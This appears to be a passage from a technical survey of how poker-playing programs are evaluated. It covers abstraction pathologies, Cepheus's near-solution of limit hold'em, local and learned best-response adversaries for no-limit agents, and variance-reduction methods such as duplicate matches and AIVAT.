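| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Most of the newer programs were less exploitable and lost less to Cepheus, so the field was moving towards equilibrium. But the losses to Cepheus were far smaller than the exploitabilities, and a less exploitable program didn't always lose less. Hyperborean 2009 was much more exploitable than its predecessor, yet it lost less. CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011, but its result wasn't measurably better.

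Polaris 2008 had narrowly beaten human professionals in a series of matches, yet Johanson calls its exploitability shocking by human standards.

### When a finer abstraction is worse

All these programs solved an abstraction of limit hold'em and used the solution in the full game. Their designers assumed that a finer abstraction, which distinguishes more hands, would give a less exploitable strategy. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, showed that this assumption can be wrong. They used Leduc hold'em, which is small enough to solve exactly. In one abstraction, the players knew only whether their private card was a king. In a finer one, they could also tell a jack from a queen. In both, they learned only whether the public card paired their own.

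The first player's strategy from the finer abstraction was exploitable for 359.9 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 272.2 for the coarser one. Even the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer abstraction came to 357.7, so the solver's choice of equilibrium explains little of the difference.

A small matrix game from the same paper shows how this happens. The version below omits two of the opponent's four options, which doesn't affect the argument. The numbers are the row player's winnings.

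| | Opponent plays c | Opponent plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Row player plays A | 8 | 0 |
| Row player plays B | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the abstraction allows the row player only B and the opponent only c. The solution is B, which wins at least 5 in the full game. If a refined abstraction also lets the row player choose A, the solution changes to always playing A, because A wins more than B against c. In the full game, however, the opponent can answer A with d and hold the row player to 0. The best strategy in the full game plays B eight times in nine and guarantees 5⅓. Adding A therefore raises the row player's exploitability from ⅓ to 5⅓, because the opponent in the abstraction cannot respond with d.

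If the abstraction leaves the opponent unrestricted, refining the player's own side can never make the solution more exploitable, because the solution is the best worst-case strategy among those available and adding strategies cannot make the best one worse. The Leduc results show how much restricting the opponent matters. Exploitability was 219.3 when the player could not identify their private card before the public card was dealt but the opponent was unrestricted. It was 491.0 when the player had complete information but the opponent was restricted to the finer of the two card groupings.

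In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues rarely saw this problem. With all four ways of grouping hands they tested, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies. Hyperborean 2009 is the exception among the competition programs. Its designers used strategy grafting, which allows a much finer abstraction by solving it in separate fragments. Bowling and colleagues attribute the program's exploitability of 441 mbb/h to grafting, which has no theoretical guarantee for exploitability. The case shows that a finer abstraction doesn't ensure a less exploitable strategy, but it doesn't show that the fineness itself was the cause.

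More computation could also increase exploitability. When Johanson and colleagues tracked two abstract strategies during solving, exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even as it kept falling in the abstract game. They describe this as overfitting. Slightly altering the game during solving, by giving the winner of each hand a 7% bonus, lowered exploitability in the real game from 267 to 261 mbb/h, perhaps because the distortion hid some of the abstraction's errors.

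CFR-BR avoids a restricted opponent by training an abstract strategy against a best response in the full game. With the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011, it cut exploitability from 106 to 37 mbb/h. Johanson then tried a much larger abstraction, which grouped hands only on the river and needed about two terabytes of memory. The resulting strategy reached 26.6 mbb/h and had almost stopped improving, which convinced him that abstraction at this scale would not bring exploitability down to 1 mbb/h.

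### Cepheus and the lifetime test

Cepheus does not use this kind of abstraction. It merges only equivalent suits and covers every remaining information set. Bowling and colleagues computed its strategy with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* reports that the run took 68 days on 4,800 processors. The researchers then used the 2011 method to calculate the strategy's exploitability as 0.986 mbb/h.

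They announced in January 2015 that limit hold'em was "essentially weakly solved". Since the strategy is not an exact equilibrium, they needed a standard for how close is close enough, and they chose a human lifetime of play. Imagine someone who knows the best response to the strategy and never makes a mistake. This person plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

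The standard deviation of a single hand, a measure of how much luck moves the result, is about 5 big blinds. Over a lifetime, luck mostly averages out, and the standard deviation of the average result falls to 5 ÷ √61,320,000, or about 0.64 mbb/h. A normally distributed result comes out at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value about one time in 20. The threshold is therefore

1.64 × 5 ÷ √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

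This is 1.05 mbb/h, which the paper rounds to 1. A perfect exploiter with that advantage would still have about a one-in-20 chance of being behind after 70 years of play.

Cepheus falls just below the threshold. An opponent who exploited it perfectly would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds in a lifetime, with a standard deviation of 39,000, and would finish behind about 6% of the time.

### The dealer's advantage

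The two best-response values also put limits on the value of the game. Cepheus's dealer strategy σ₁ loses at most B(σ₁) to anyone, so the dealer seat must be worth at least −B(σ₁). Cepheus's strategy in the other seat, σ₂, never lets the dealer win more than B(σ₂). The value of the dealer seat, v₁, therefore satisfies

−B(σ₁) ≤ v₁ ≤ B(σ₂)

This is how Bowling and colleagues obtained their limits of 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h. The gap between them is B(σ₁) + B(σ₂), twice the exploitability, or 2 × 0.986 = 1.97, which rounds to 2.0. The limits are calculated rather than estimated from a sample of hands, so they have no sampling error, and they prove that the dealer has the advantage in limit hold'em.

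A much weaker strategy than Cepheus could also have proved that the dealer has an advantage. CFR-BR's exploitability of 37.1 mbb/h places the dealer's equilibrium winnings within a range about 74 mbb/h wide. That range must contain the true value, which is at least 87.7 mbb/h, so it cannot extend down to zero. Measuring the advantage precisely required Cepheus.

### What "essentially solved" leaves open

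Cepheus passes the lifetime test, but its perfect exploiter would still get a statistically significant result in about 46% of lifetimes. This assumes that a result is significant if it is at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero. The expected result after a lifetime of play is 1.54 standard deviations above zero. The test's threshold also depends on the player being human. Two computers could play ten times as many hands, which would lower the threshold to 0.33 mbb/h, and Cepheus would fail the test.

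The word "weakly" comes from a classification by the computer scientist Victor Allis. A game is ultra-weakly solved when its value is known, and weakly solved when strategies are known that achieve this value from the start of the game. It is strongly solved when strategies are known that achieve the value of every position. Bowling and colleagues point out that strong solving isn't well defined for poker, because the value of a position can differ from one equilibrium to another.

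A weak solution can still play badly in situations it rarely enters. As the dealer, Cepheus makes the last permitted pre-flop raise with a pair of aces less than 0.01% of the time. The best-response calculation weights each situation by how often Cepheus's play leads there, so mistakes after that raise would hardly affect the figure of 0.986. Players who consult Cepheus about such a hand can't take its low exploitability as evidence that the advice is good.

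## Lower bounds on exploitability in no-limit hold'em

Nobody can calculate the exact exploitability of a serious agent in full no-limit hold'em. The 2011 method needed 76 days of processor time for limit hold'em, and the standard no-limit game has about 2 × 10^147 times as many decision points, a gap too large for faster computers to close. Some agents also work out each decision during the hand, so they have no stored strategy for a program to examine.

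Researchers play an adversary against the agent and measure how much the adversary wins. No opponent can win more on average than a best response, so the adversary's average winnings over both seats are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. These winnings are estimated from a sample of hands, so the measured bound is subject to sampling error.

### Local best response

The standard adversary is local best response (LBR), which Lisý and Bowling designed to require little computation (*Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, 2016). It needs access to the agent's strategy but computes nothing in advance. It plays ordinary hands and chooses each action as follows.

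1. At the start of a hand, LBR gives equal probability to every pair of cards the agent could hold.
2. After each action by the agent, LBR applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the agent would take that action with it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.
3. To value a call or a check, LBR deals out every possible set of remaining public cards and finds w, its average chance of winning the showdown. If the pot is P and calling costs k, the call is worth wP − (1 − w)k.
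4. To value a bet or raise of a further b chips, LBR looks up how often the agent would fold each hand. This gives a total folding probability f, and a new chance of winning, w′, against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + b) − (1 − w′)(k + b)].
5. Folding is worth zero. LBR takes the most valuable action and folds if none is worth more than that.

For example, suppose the pot is 10 big blinds on the river, and the agent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. The agent checks 20% of its strong hands and 80% of its weak ones. After a check, the chance of a strong hand falls from 50% to 20%. LBR has a middling hand that beats only the weak ones, so checking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 big blinds. Now suppose the agent would answer a pot-sized bet by calling with every strong hand and folding half of the weak ones. Then f is 0.4 and w′ is 2/3, so the bet is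 worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 10) = 10 big blinds

LBR therefore bets. The calculation ignores the possibility that the agent will raise. On earlier rounds it also ignores all later betting, because LBR always assumes that both players will check or call until the end. This assumption can make LBR play badly, but the bound is still valid because it depends on what LBR actually wins.

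Tests on simple strategies show how much this shortsightedness can reduce LBR's winnings. Against an agent that always calls, the best plan is to wait for the river and bet all 200 big blinds whenever the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half of all hands, and the bet wins three times in four, for an average profit of 200 × ½ × (¾ − ¼) = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won 34.0 ± 0.5 big blinds per hand when it could bet on any round, because it moved all-in as soon as it was a slight favourite. When Lisý and Bowling made it call until the turn, it won 49.0 ± 0.4. The ± figures here and below are 95% confidence intervals.

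### The competition agents

Lisý and Bowling then tested four no-limit agents from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Two were the University of Alberta's Hyperborean 2013 and Hyperborean 2014. The others were Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in 2016. The team behind that year's winner, Baby Tartanian8, could not support the test in time. All four grouped similar hands together, and their strategies covered only a few bet sizes. A fifth agent, Full Cards, distinguished every hand but covered only pot-sized and all-in bets. Its strategy was so large that the researchers computed it for stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200.

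The experiments varied which actions LBR could consider, and when. In the widest setting it had 56 bet sizes, from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in. In several settings it could only check or call before the turn. Each result comes from 50,000 deals, played once from each seat.

| LBR's permitted actions | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
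|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call, all rounds | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 | −424 ± 37 |
| Fold and call, turn and river | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | 390 ± 55 | −819 ± 52 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, turn and river | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 | −536 ± 87 |
| The agent's own bet sizes, turn and river | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – | −536 ± 87 |
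| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 | 1,607 ± 76 |
| 56 bet sizes, turn and river | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 | 2,403 ± 87 |

*LBR's winnings in mbb/h. A negative figure means that LBR lost.*

Every figure in a column is a valid lower bound on that agent's exploitability, so the largest is the most informative. All four competition agents were exploitable for more than 3,000 mbb/h, over four times the 750 mbb/h that a player loses by folding every hand. They were among the best no-limit programs of their time, and the top three in 2016 finished within 24 mbb/h of one another in their matches.

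The results also depend heavily on LBR's permitted actions. When LBR could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won only 619 mbb/h from Hyperborean 2013, less than it won without betting. A perfect adversary could never do worse with more options, but LBR bets too early, when it has little information about the agent's hand, and often makes the agent fold when waiting would have won a larger pot. Too few options can also hide a weakness. *DeepStack*'s supplement reports that LBR won only 250 mbb/h from an always-folding agent when LBR could only fold or call, because that agent checks when nobody bets.

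The best LBR setting against one agent may not suit another. Calling through the first two rounds greatly improved LBR's results against the 2016 Slumbot, but *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports that this no longer helped against a newer version. The bound of 4,020 mbb/h applies only to the 2016 program.

### Card grouping or missing bet sizes

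An agent that plans for only a few bet sizes has to treat any other bet as one of them, a step called translation. The earlier river game shows how this loses money. With a pot of 1 big blind, the caller should call half the time against a bet of 1 and a third of the time against a bet of 2. An agent that treats a bet of 2 as a bet of 1 calls it half the time. A bettor who bets 2 with every best hand and never bluffs then wins an average of 1,000 mbb, compared with 833 against a perfect caller.

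Bet translation explains little of what LBR won from the two Hyperborean agents. LBR still won more than 4,700 mbb/h from each when it used only bet sizes that the agents had planned for and so never had to translate. Adding other sizes raised the figure by 319 mbb/h for the 2013 agent and didn't raise it for the 2014 one. Lisý and Bowling therefore attribute most of the loss to card grouping. They did not know exactly which sizes Slumbot and Act1 had planned for, but thought that pot-sized and all-in bets were almost certainly among them. Those bets alone were enough for LBR to win most of what it could from these two agents.

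Schmid instead attributes the weakness of abstraction-based agents to translation. That fits the results for Full Cards, which beat LBR by 536 mbb/h when LBR used only the bet sizes Full Cards had planned for, but lost 2,403 when LBR could use others. LBR won 1,849 with just four unplanned sizes, the minimum bet and bets of two, four and eight times the pot. When Full Cards translated each unplanned bet randomly to one of the nearest planned sizes, instead of always to the same one, its loss fell only to 1,981 ± 224. But translation can't explain how LBR beat the Hyperborean agents using their own bet sizes. An agent with limited memory can distinguish fewer hands or plan for fewer bet sizes, and LBR found a large weakness either way. These explanations cover only the mistakes that LBR could exploit, which may be a small part of the total.

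### Act1 and Slumbot

Slumbot finished just ahead of Act1 in the 2016 competition. Moravčík and colleagues say that the two were statistically indistinguishable in direct play, within 20 mbb/h of each other, but that Act1 was 1,300 mbb/h less exploitable as measured by LBR. They argue from this case that match results are a poor guide to how close an agent is to equilibrium.

The gap between Slumbot and Act1 depends on which bet sizes LBR can use and on which rounds. With pot-sized and all-in bets on the last two rounds, LBR won 1,423 mbb/h more from Slumbot than from Act1. With 56 bet sizes on the same rounds, it won 461 mbb/h more from Slumbot. With 56 sizes on every round, it won 1,666 mbb/h more from Act1. Slumbot's largest bound across settings is 718 mbb/h higher than Act1's.

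None of these gaps is a difference in exploitability. Slumbot was exploitable for at least about 4,000 mbb/h and Act1 for at least about 3,300, but Act1's true figure could be higher than Slumbot's. Showing that Act1 was less exploitable would require an upper bound for Act1, which LBR can't provide. The results show that two agents can play each other almost evenly while both have weaknesses worth thousands of mbb/h to the right opponent. Neither agent was built to look for such weaknesses, so their match didn't reveal them.

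### DeepStack's result

DeepStack, the program that beat professional players in 2016, avoids translation by solving a new problem at each decision, starting from the actual pot and public cards. It searches to the end of the betting round and uses neural networks to estimate what happens after that. Moravčík and colleagues ran LBR against it and compared the results with those for Full Cards.

| LBR's permitted actions | Full Cards | DeepStack |
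|---|---|---|
| Fold and call, all rounds | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, turn and river | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes, turn and river | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes, flop only | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

*LBR's winnings in mbb/h.*

LBR lost to DeepStack in every setting. The last setting targeted the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its neural networks. Changing the bet sizes that DeepStack considered didn't help LBR either. Full Cards had lost heavily to unusual bet sizes, so these results are good evidence that DeepStack did not share that weakness.

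The losses of local best response (LBR) to DeepStack don't show that DeepStack's exploitability was low. Exploitability is never negative, so a lower bound of −383 mbb/h is uninformative, and *DeepStack* lists the program's lower bound as zero. A program can beat LBR by several hundred mbb/h and still have a real weakness. For example, with play restricted to the bet sizes in Full Cards' plan, an exact best response would have won 90 mbb/h from it, while LBR lost 536 mbb/h.

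A mathematical guarantee would be stronger evidence. Moravčík and colleagues prove that DeepStack's method has low exploitability if its neural networks are accurate and it does enough computation at each decision. But the proof requires DeepStack to consider every legal bet, and the version that played considered only a few so that it could act at human speed. They conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than the older agents, or finding its flaws takes a more sophisticated search than LBR's.

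*OpenHoldem* reports a similar result for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. LBR lost to the agent by about 336 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove the agent flawless but still describes its exploitability as low. The evidence is too weak to support that claim, because LBR also lost to Full Cards until it was allowed to make the right bets.

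### Learned best responses

A stronger adversary can learn to beat the agent instead of following a fixed rule. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, it is part of the environment, and finding a best response becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Timbers and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with search in a method called approximate best response (ABR).

At each decision, ABR samples possible hands for the agent, using the same exact probabilities that LBR calculates. For each sample, it plays out a continuation and updates its estimate of each available action's value. A neural network guides the choice of actions to explore and estimates the value of positions where the search stops. ABR then trains the network on the results of the search and of complete games. It can therefore learn to set up a profitable situation several actions in advance, which LBR can't do.

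The researchers could compare ABR with an exact best response in small games. The figures below are NashConv values, measured in chips per game for Leduc hold'em and in wins and losses for Liar's Dice, a bluffing game played with hidden dice.

| Game and agent | Found by ABR | Exact value | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, random play (table of values) | 4.72 | 4.74 | 99.6% |
| Leduc, random play (neural network) | 4.07 | 4.74 | 85.9% |
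| Leduc, trained agent | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93.3% |
| Liar's Dice, random play (neural network) | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94.2% |
| Liar's Dice, trained agent | 1.53 | 1.58 | 96.8% |

The neural network versions of ABR underestimated exploitability by up to 14% even in tiny games, and large games require a neural network. ABR also isn't always better than LBR. In hold'em, ABR found 98.9% of the exploitability of random play, compared with LBR's 64.6%. Against an agent that always calls, ABR found only 69% and LBR found 99.1%, because LBR's assumption about later betting happens to describe that agent exactly. The paper describes this game as no-limit, but its exact values match limit hold'em, where always calling is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/h. In no-limit with 200-big-blind stacks, the figure is about 50,000 mbb/h. These tests therefore don't show how well ABR would measure the exploitability of a strong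 no-limit agent.

A learned adversary can also miss a weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained ABR against their own chess program. ABR learned to beat an early version but not later ones, probably because it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. The later program was still far from perfect, since it lost to the stronger settings of the chess engine Stockfish. In Go, where their program was much stronger, ABR found a way to win by exploiting the program's mistakes about how the computer scores a finished board.

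ABR also requires a lot of computation. In Leduc it took 150 seconds, while an exact best response takes 30 microseconds. The chess and Go experiments used 68 specialised processors for a day. For a poker agent, LBR is still the sensible first test, and a learned adversary is most useful when LBR fails to exploit the agent.

Simpler learned adversaries can learn just by playing against the agent, without seeing its action probabilities. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained one adversary for each seat against Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The adversaries won about 0.25 units per round from Solly's later versions, which the paper rightly treats as a lower bound on exploitability.

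### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Few recent no-limit agents have had either kind of test. One exception is MMPO, from *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026). It learned by playing itself for four days, does not group cards, and can choose any bet size. In 900,000 hands against the current Slumbot, it won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h, which is effectively a draw.

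MMPO's LBR figure is −1,622.7 ± 158.9. The minus sign probably means that MMPO lost to LBR, because the accompanying graph shows MMPO's results against its opponents. If it meant that LBR lost, LBR would have lost more than twice as much as it would by folding every hand. If MMPO did lose, it is exploitable for at least about 1,460 mbb/h, and avoiding abstraction, such as card grouping and fixed bet sizes, is evidently not enough to bring an agent close to equilibrium.

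For the other recent agents, the published evidence appears to consist of matches.

| Agent | LBR or learned adversary | Match result (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| MMPO (Kubíček and colleagues) | LBR probably wins 1,623 ± 159 | +13.5 ± 36.7 against Slumbot |
| GTO Wizard AI (Provost and colleagues) | None | +194 ± 41 against Slumbot |
| GPT-5.5 with expert advice (Li and colleagues) | None | −57 ± 21 against GTO Wizard AI |
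| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert advice (Li and colleagues) | None | −80 ± 29 against GTO Wizard AI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with expert advice (Li and colleagues) | None | −87 ± 64 against GTO Wizard AI |

*BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games for training agents, likewise reports exploitability for Kuhn poker and Leduc. For heads-up hold'em, it instead evaluates its agents by their results against ReBeL, an earlier program that combines learning with search.

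The rate at which a player loses a match is a lower bound on its exploitability, so Li and colleagues' results show that Claude Opus 4.6 is exploitable for roughly 50 mbb/h or more, even with expert advice. The true figure is probably far higher, because GTO Wizard AI aims for equilibrium rather than targeting its opponent's mistakes. The matches provide no such bound for GTO Wizard AI, because it won all of them.

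Running LBR on a language model would take a lot of computation, because it requires finding out what the agent would do with every hand it might hold, after every bet under consideration. Lisý and Bowling estimate that n bet sizes can require up to 1,326n + 1 times the computation of an ordinary match, or 2,653 times with just two sizes. At that rate, the 5,000-hand test that Provost and colleagues gave each model could take as much computation as 13 million ordinary hands. A model that returns a single action instead of probabilities would need even more, because researchers would have to repeat each question many times to estimate how often it folds. Agents that solve for all their possible hands at once, as DeepStack does, need much less, about n + 1 times the computation of a match.

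## How many hands a win rate needs

A match only estimates a win rate, because the average over a sample of hands includes luck. Luck has an especially large effect in no-limit hold'em. With stacks of 200 big blinds, losing an all-in pot instead of winning it changes a player's result by 400 big blinds, which moves the average over a 5,000-hand match by 80 mbb/h.

### Standard error and sample size

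Let s be the standard deviation of a single hand's result. If the N hands of a match are independent, the standard error of the average, roughly its typical distance from the true win rate, is

SE = s ÷ √N

In a long match, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average contains the true win rate about 95% of the time. A 95% interval of ±E therefore requires

N = (1.96 × s ÷ E)²

Suppose s is 10 big blinds, or 10,000 mbb. An interval of ±50 mbb/h then needs (1.96 × 10,000 ÷ 50)² = 392², or about 154,000 hands. Cutting s to a third reduces the number to about 17,000. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many hands.

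A standard deviation of ten big blinds per hand is low for no-limit. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) measured 13 big blinds in *AIVAT*, over a million hands between two copies of a weak agent with 100-big-blind stacks. Moravčík and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±220 mbb/h for the 44,852 hands that professionals played against DeepStack with the usual 200-big-blind stacks, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand.

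| Game | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands for ±50 mbb/h |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | 5 | 38,000 |
| No-limit, 100-big-blind stacks | 13 | 259,000 |
| No-limit, 200-big-blind stacks | 24 | 868,000 |

Provost and colleagues spent $1,915 to have GPT-5.4 play 5,000 hands. At that price, 868,000 hands would cost more than $330,000.

The standard deviation also depends on who is playing. Among the professionals who played 3,000 hands against DeepStack, it ranged from about 16 to 28 big blinds. Short matches can badly underestimate it, because large pots are rare. One participant who played only 76 hands had an interval of ±694 mbb/h, which is narrower than some of the intervals from 3,000 hands and implies a standard deviation of only 3 big blinds. Those 76 hands probably included few large pots.

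An interval of ±50 mbb/h is also too wide to detect a true advantage of 50 mbb/h reliably, because about half of such matches would produce an interval that includes zero. Getting a significant result 80% of the time takes twice as many hands, or about 314,000 when the standard deviation is 10 big blinds.

Comparing two agents through a common opponent adds error because both win rates are uncertain. If the matches are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) notes that Dong Kim lost the least of the four professionals who played the program Libratus, but the variance was too high to compare the four statistically.

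These formulas fail if the hands are not independent. The organisers of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition ran extra matches to separate the top four agents, but a fault in the random seeds made every extra match use the same sequence of cards. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, announced that this had biased the matches and invalidated the posted results. Replaying one sequence many times averages out the luck in the agents' random choices, but not any advantage the cards give to one agent.

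### Duplicate matches

A duplicate match replays the same cards with the seats swapped. In an example from *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023), Alice has the ace and king of spades in seat 1, and Bob has the two and seven of hearts in seat 2. They then replay the deal with Bob in seat 1 holding the ace and king. Suppose Alice won 6 big blinds with the good hand and Bob wins only 4 with it. Alice is 2 big blinds ahead over the two hands, an average of 1 per hand. The paper's "duplicate score" compares what Alice and Bob won in the same seat, so it would be 2, twice the ordinary win rate.

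Because the two hands share their cards, each pair counts as one independent result. If ρ is the correlation between Alice's results in the two hands, the standard error over N hands is

SE = s × √((1 + ρ) ÷ N)

Swapping seats helps when ρ is negative, meaning that the player who does well with one side of the deal tends to do badly with the other. Luck cancels only if the two hands play out similarly. If Alice gets all her chips in with ace-king and Bob wins a small pot with it, most of the luck remains, so the reduction in hands needed can be modest. When Lisý and Bowling combined duplicate play with averaging over the hands the opponent could have held, their confidence intervals shrank by only about 20%, equivalent to needing 36% fewer hands.

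People, unlike programs, can't replay a deal without remembering it. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* explains that in the 2015 match between professionals and the program Claudico, each professional had a partner who played the same hands against Claudico with the cards reversed. The professionals won by 92 mbb/h over 80,000 hands, but Burch and colleagues considered the result only on the edge of statistical significance.

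### How AIVAT removes luck

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, estimates the luck in each hand and subtracts it, using a standard statistical method called control variates. Suppose X is the result of a hand, and L is a measure of luck that averages zero. Then X − L has the same average as X, and it varies less if L tends to be high when X is high. If L is scaled to remove as much variance as possible, the fraction of variance left is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between L and X (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*). A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance and 44% of the standard deviation.

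AIVAT measures luck with a value function, which estimates how much each situation is worth to a player. The luck in an event is the estimated value after it minus the average estimated value over everything that could have happened.

Suppose the river card completes a player's flush 20% of the time. The value function estimates the player's result at +15 big blinds with the flush and −5 without it, for an average of −1. If the flush arrives, the player has had 16 big blinds of good luck, so a final win of 20 counts as 4. If it doesn't, the player has had 4 big blinds of bad luck, so a final loss of 5 counts as a loss of 1. The luck averages zero, since 0.2 × 16 − 0.8 × 4 = 0.

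An earlier method, MIVAT, corrects only for luck in the cards, while AIVAT also corrects for luck in the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. If an agent is known to bluff half the time with a certain hand, each decision to bluff is effectively a coin toss. AIVAT does not correct for the opponent's choices when their probabilities are unknown.

AIVAT also averages over the hands the agent could have held. The opponent can't see the agent's cards, so the opponent's actions would have been just as likely against any of those hands. The unknown probabilities of those actions therefore cancel, and AIVAT can weight each hand using only the deal and the agent's strategy. But the evaluator needs the opponent's cards, even when a hand ends in a fold.

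AIVAT works when only one player's strategy is known, because one player's win is the other's loss. In the benchmark by Provost and colleagues, the known strategy is GTO Wizard AI's. AIVAT can therefore assess a language model that returns single actions without probabilities. Testing such a model with local best response would take a great deal of computation.

### A correction worked by hand

The earlier river game, with a pot and a bet of 1 big blind each, shows all the steps. The equilibrium bettor bets every best hand and half of the worthless ones. This means he bets 75% of all hands, and two thirds of the hands he bets are the best hand. The evaluator knows the bettor's strategy but not the caller's.

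1. **Average over the bettor's possible hands.** When the caller calls, the best hand wins 2,000 mbb and a bluff loses 1,000. The average is ⅔ × 2,000 − ⅓ × 1,000 = 1,000. When the caller folds, either hand wins 1,000. When the bettor checks, the hand is worthless and wins nothing.
2. **Estimate the value before the bettor's choice.** Suppose the value function gives 1,000 for a bet and 0 for a check. The average is 0.75 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 0 = 750.
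3. **Subtract the luck.** A bet is 1,000 − 750 = 250 of good luck, and a check is 750 of bad luck. The estimate is therefore 1,000 − 250 = 750 after a bet and 0 + 750 = 750 after a check.

The estimate from every hand is exactly 750 mbb, the correct value. The chips won would have been −1,000, 0, 1,000 or 2,000 mbb, with a standard deviation of 968 mbb against a caller who calls half the time.

This value function was perfect, but suppose a poor one gives 400 for a bet and 200 for a check, an average of 350. A bet then counts as 50 of good luck and a check as 150 of bad luck, so the estimates are 950 and 150. These still average 0.75 × 950 + 0.25 × 150 = 750, but their standard deviation is 346.

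The average is right for any pair of values because AIVAT compares each value with the average of the same values, weighted by the true probabilities of betting and checking, so the corrections average to zero. Burch and colleagues prove that, over the whole game, the estimate is unbiased for any value function fixed in advance. A bad value function can still increase the variance. With values of −1,000 for a bet and +1,000 for a check, the estimates would be 1,500 and −1,500, which vary more than the chips won or lost.

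The corrections can change which player appears to have won. GPT-5.4 won 290 mbb/h in chips from GTO Wizard AI over 5,000 hands. Averaging over GTO Wizard AI's possible hands reduced that to 55. The benchmark then subtracted 96 for lucky cards and 138 for random choices by GTO Wizard AI that favoured GPT-5.4, leaving GPT-5.4 with a loss of 178 mbb/h.

If an estimate is unbiased, players also can't raise their expected score by playing to suit the measurement. This matters when their pay depends on the score. Dong Kim, for example, played 7,500 hands against the program ReBeL for $0.75 to $2 a hand, depending on a variance-reduced score.

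### How much AIVAT saves

Burch and colleagues compared the methods on the same million hands that gave the deviation of 13 big blinds.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands for ±50 mbb/h |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 13.0 | 259,000 |
| MIVAT | 10.6 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT with averaging over possible hands | 8.0 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 25,000 |

AIVAT cut the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, even though its value function came from a very small abstraction that didn't distinguish between most card situations. With DeepStack's own value function, AIVAT narrowed the interval over all the professionals' hands from ±220 to ±40 mbb/h, which is equivalent to playing 30 times as many hands. Moravčík and colleagues give the reduction in standard deviation as 85%, which would be equivalent to 44 times as many.

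The saving also depends on the opponent. In Leduc hold'em, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players used the equilibrium strategy on which the value function was based. It removed only 48% to 75% when one player called or raised at random. In that case, AIVAT did slightly worse using both players' strategies than using only the equilibrium player's, because the value function was inaccurate for the random player's situations.

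### Choosing the value function after the match

The proof assumes that the value function doesn't depend on the hands it evaluates. To show what can happen when it does, Kim and Sandholm used 10,000 hands that Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, had played against professionals. They gave the value function a separate adjustable number for every situation that came up or could have come up instead, then tuned those numbers to minimise the variance of the results.

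All 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/h, with standard errors between 25 and 113. They can't all have won, because the players can only win chips from one another. The researchers then tuned the numbers to make a chosen player's result as significant as possible in either direction. They could make any player a significant winner or a significant loser on the same hands. Every one of these results was more than 19 standard errors from zero.

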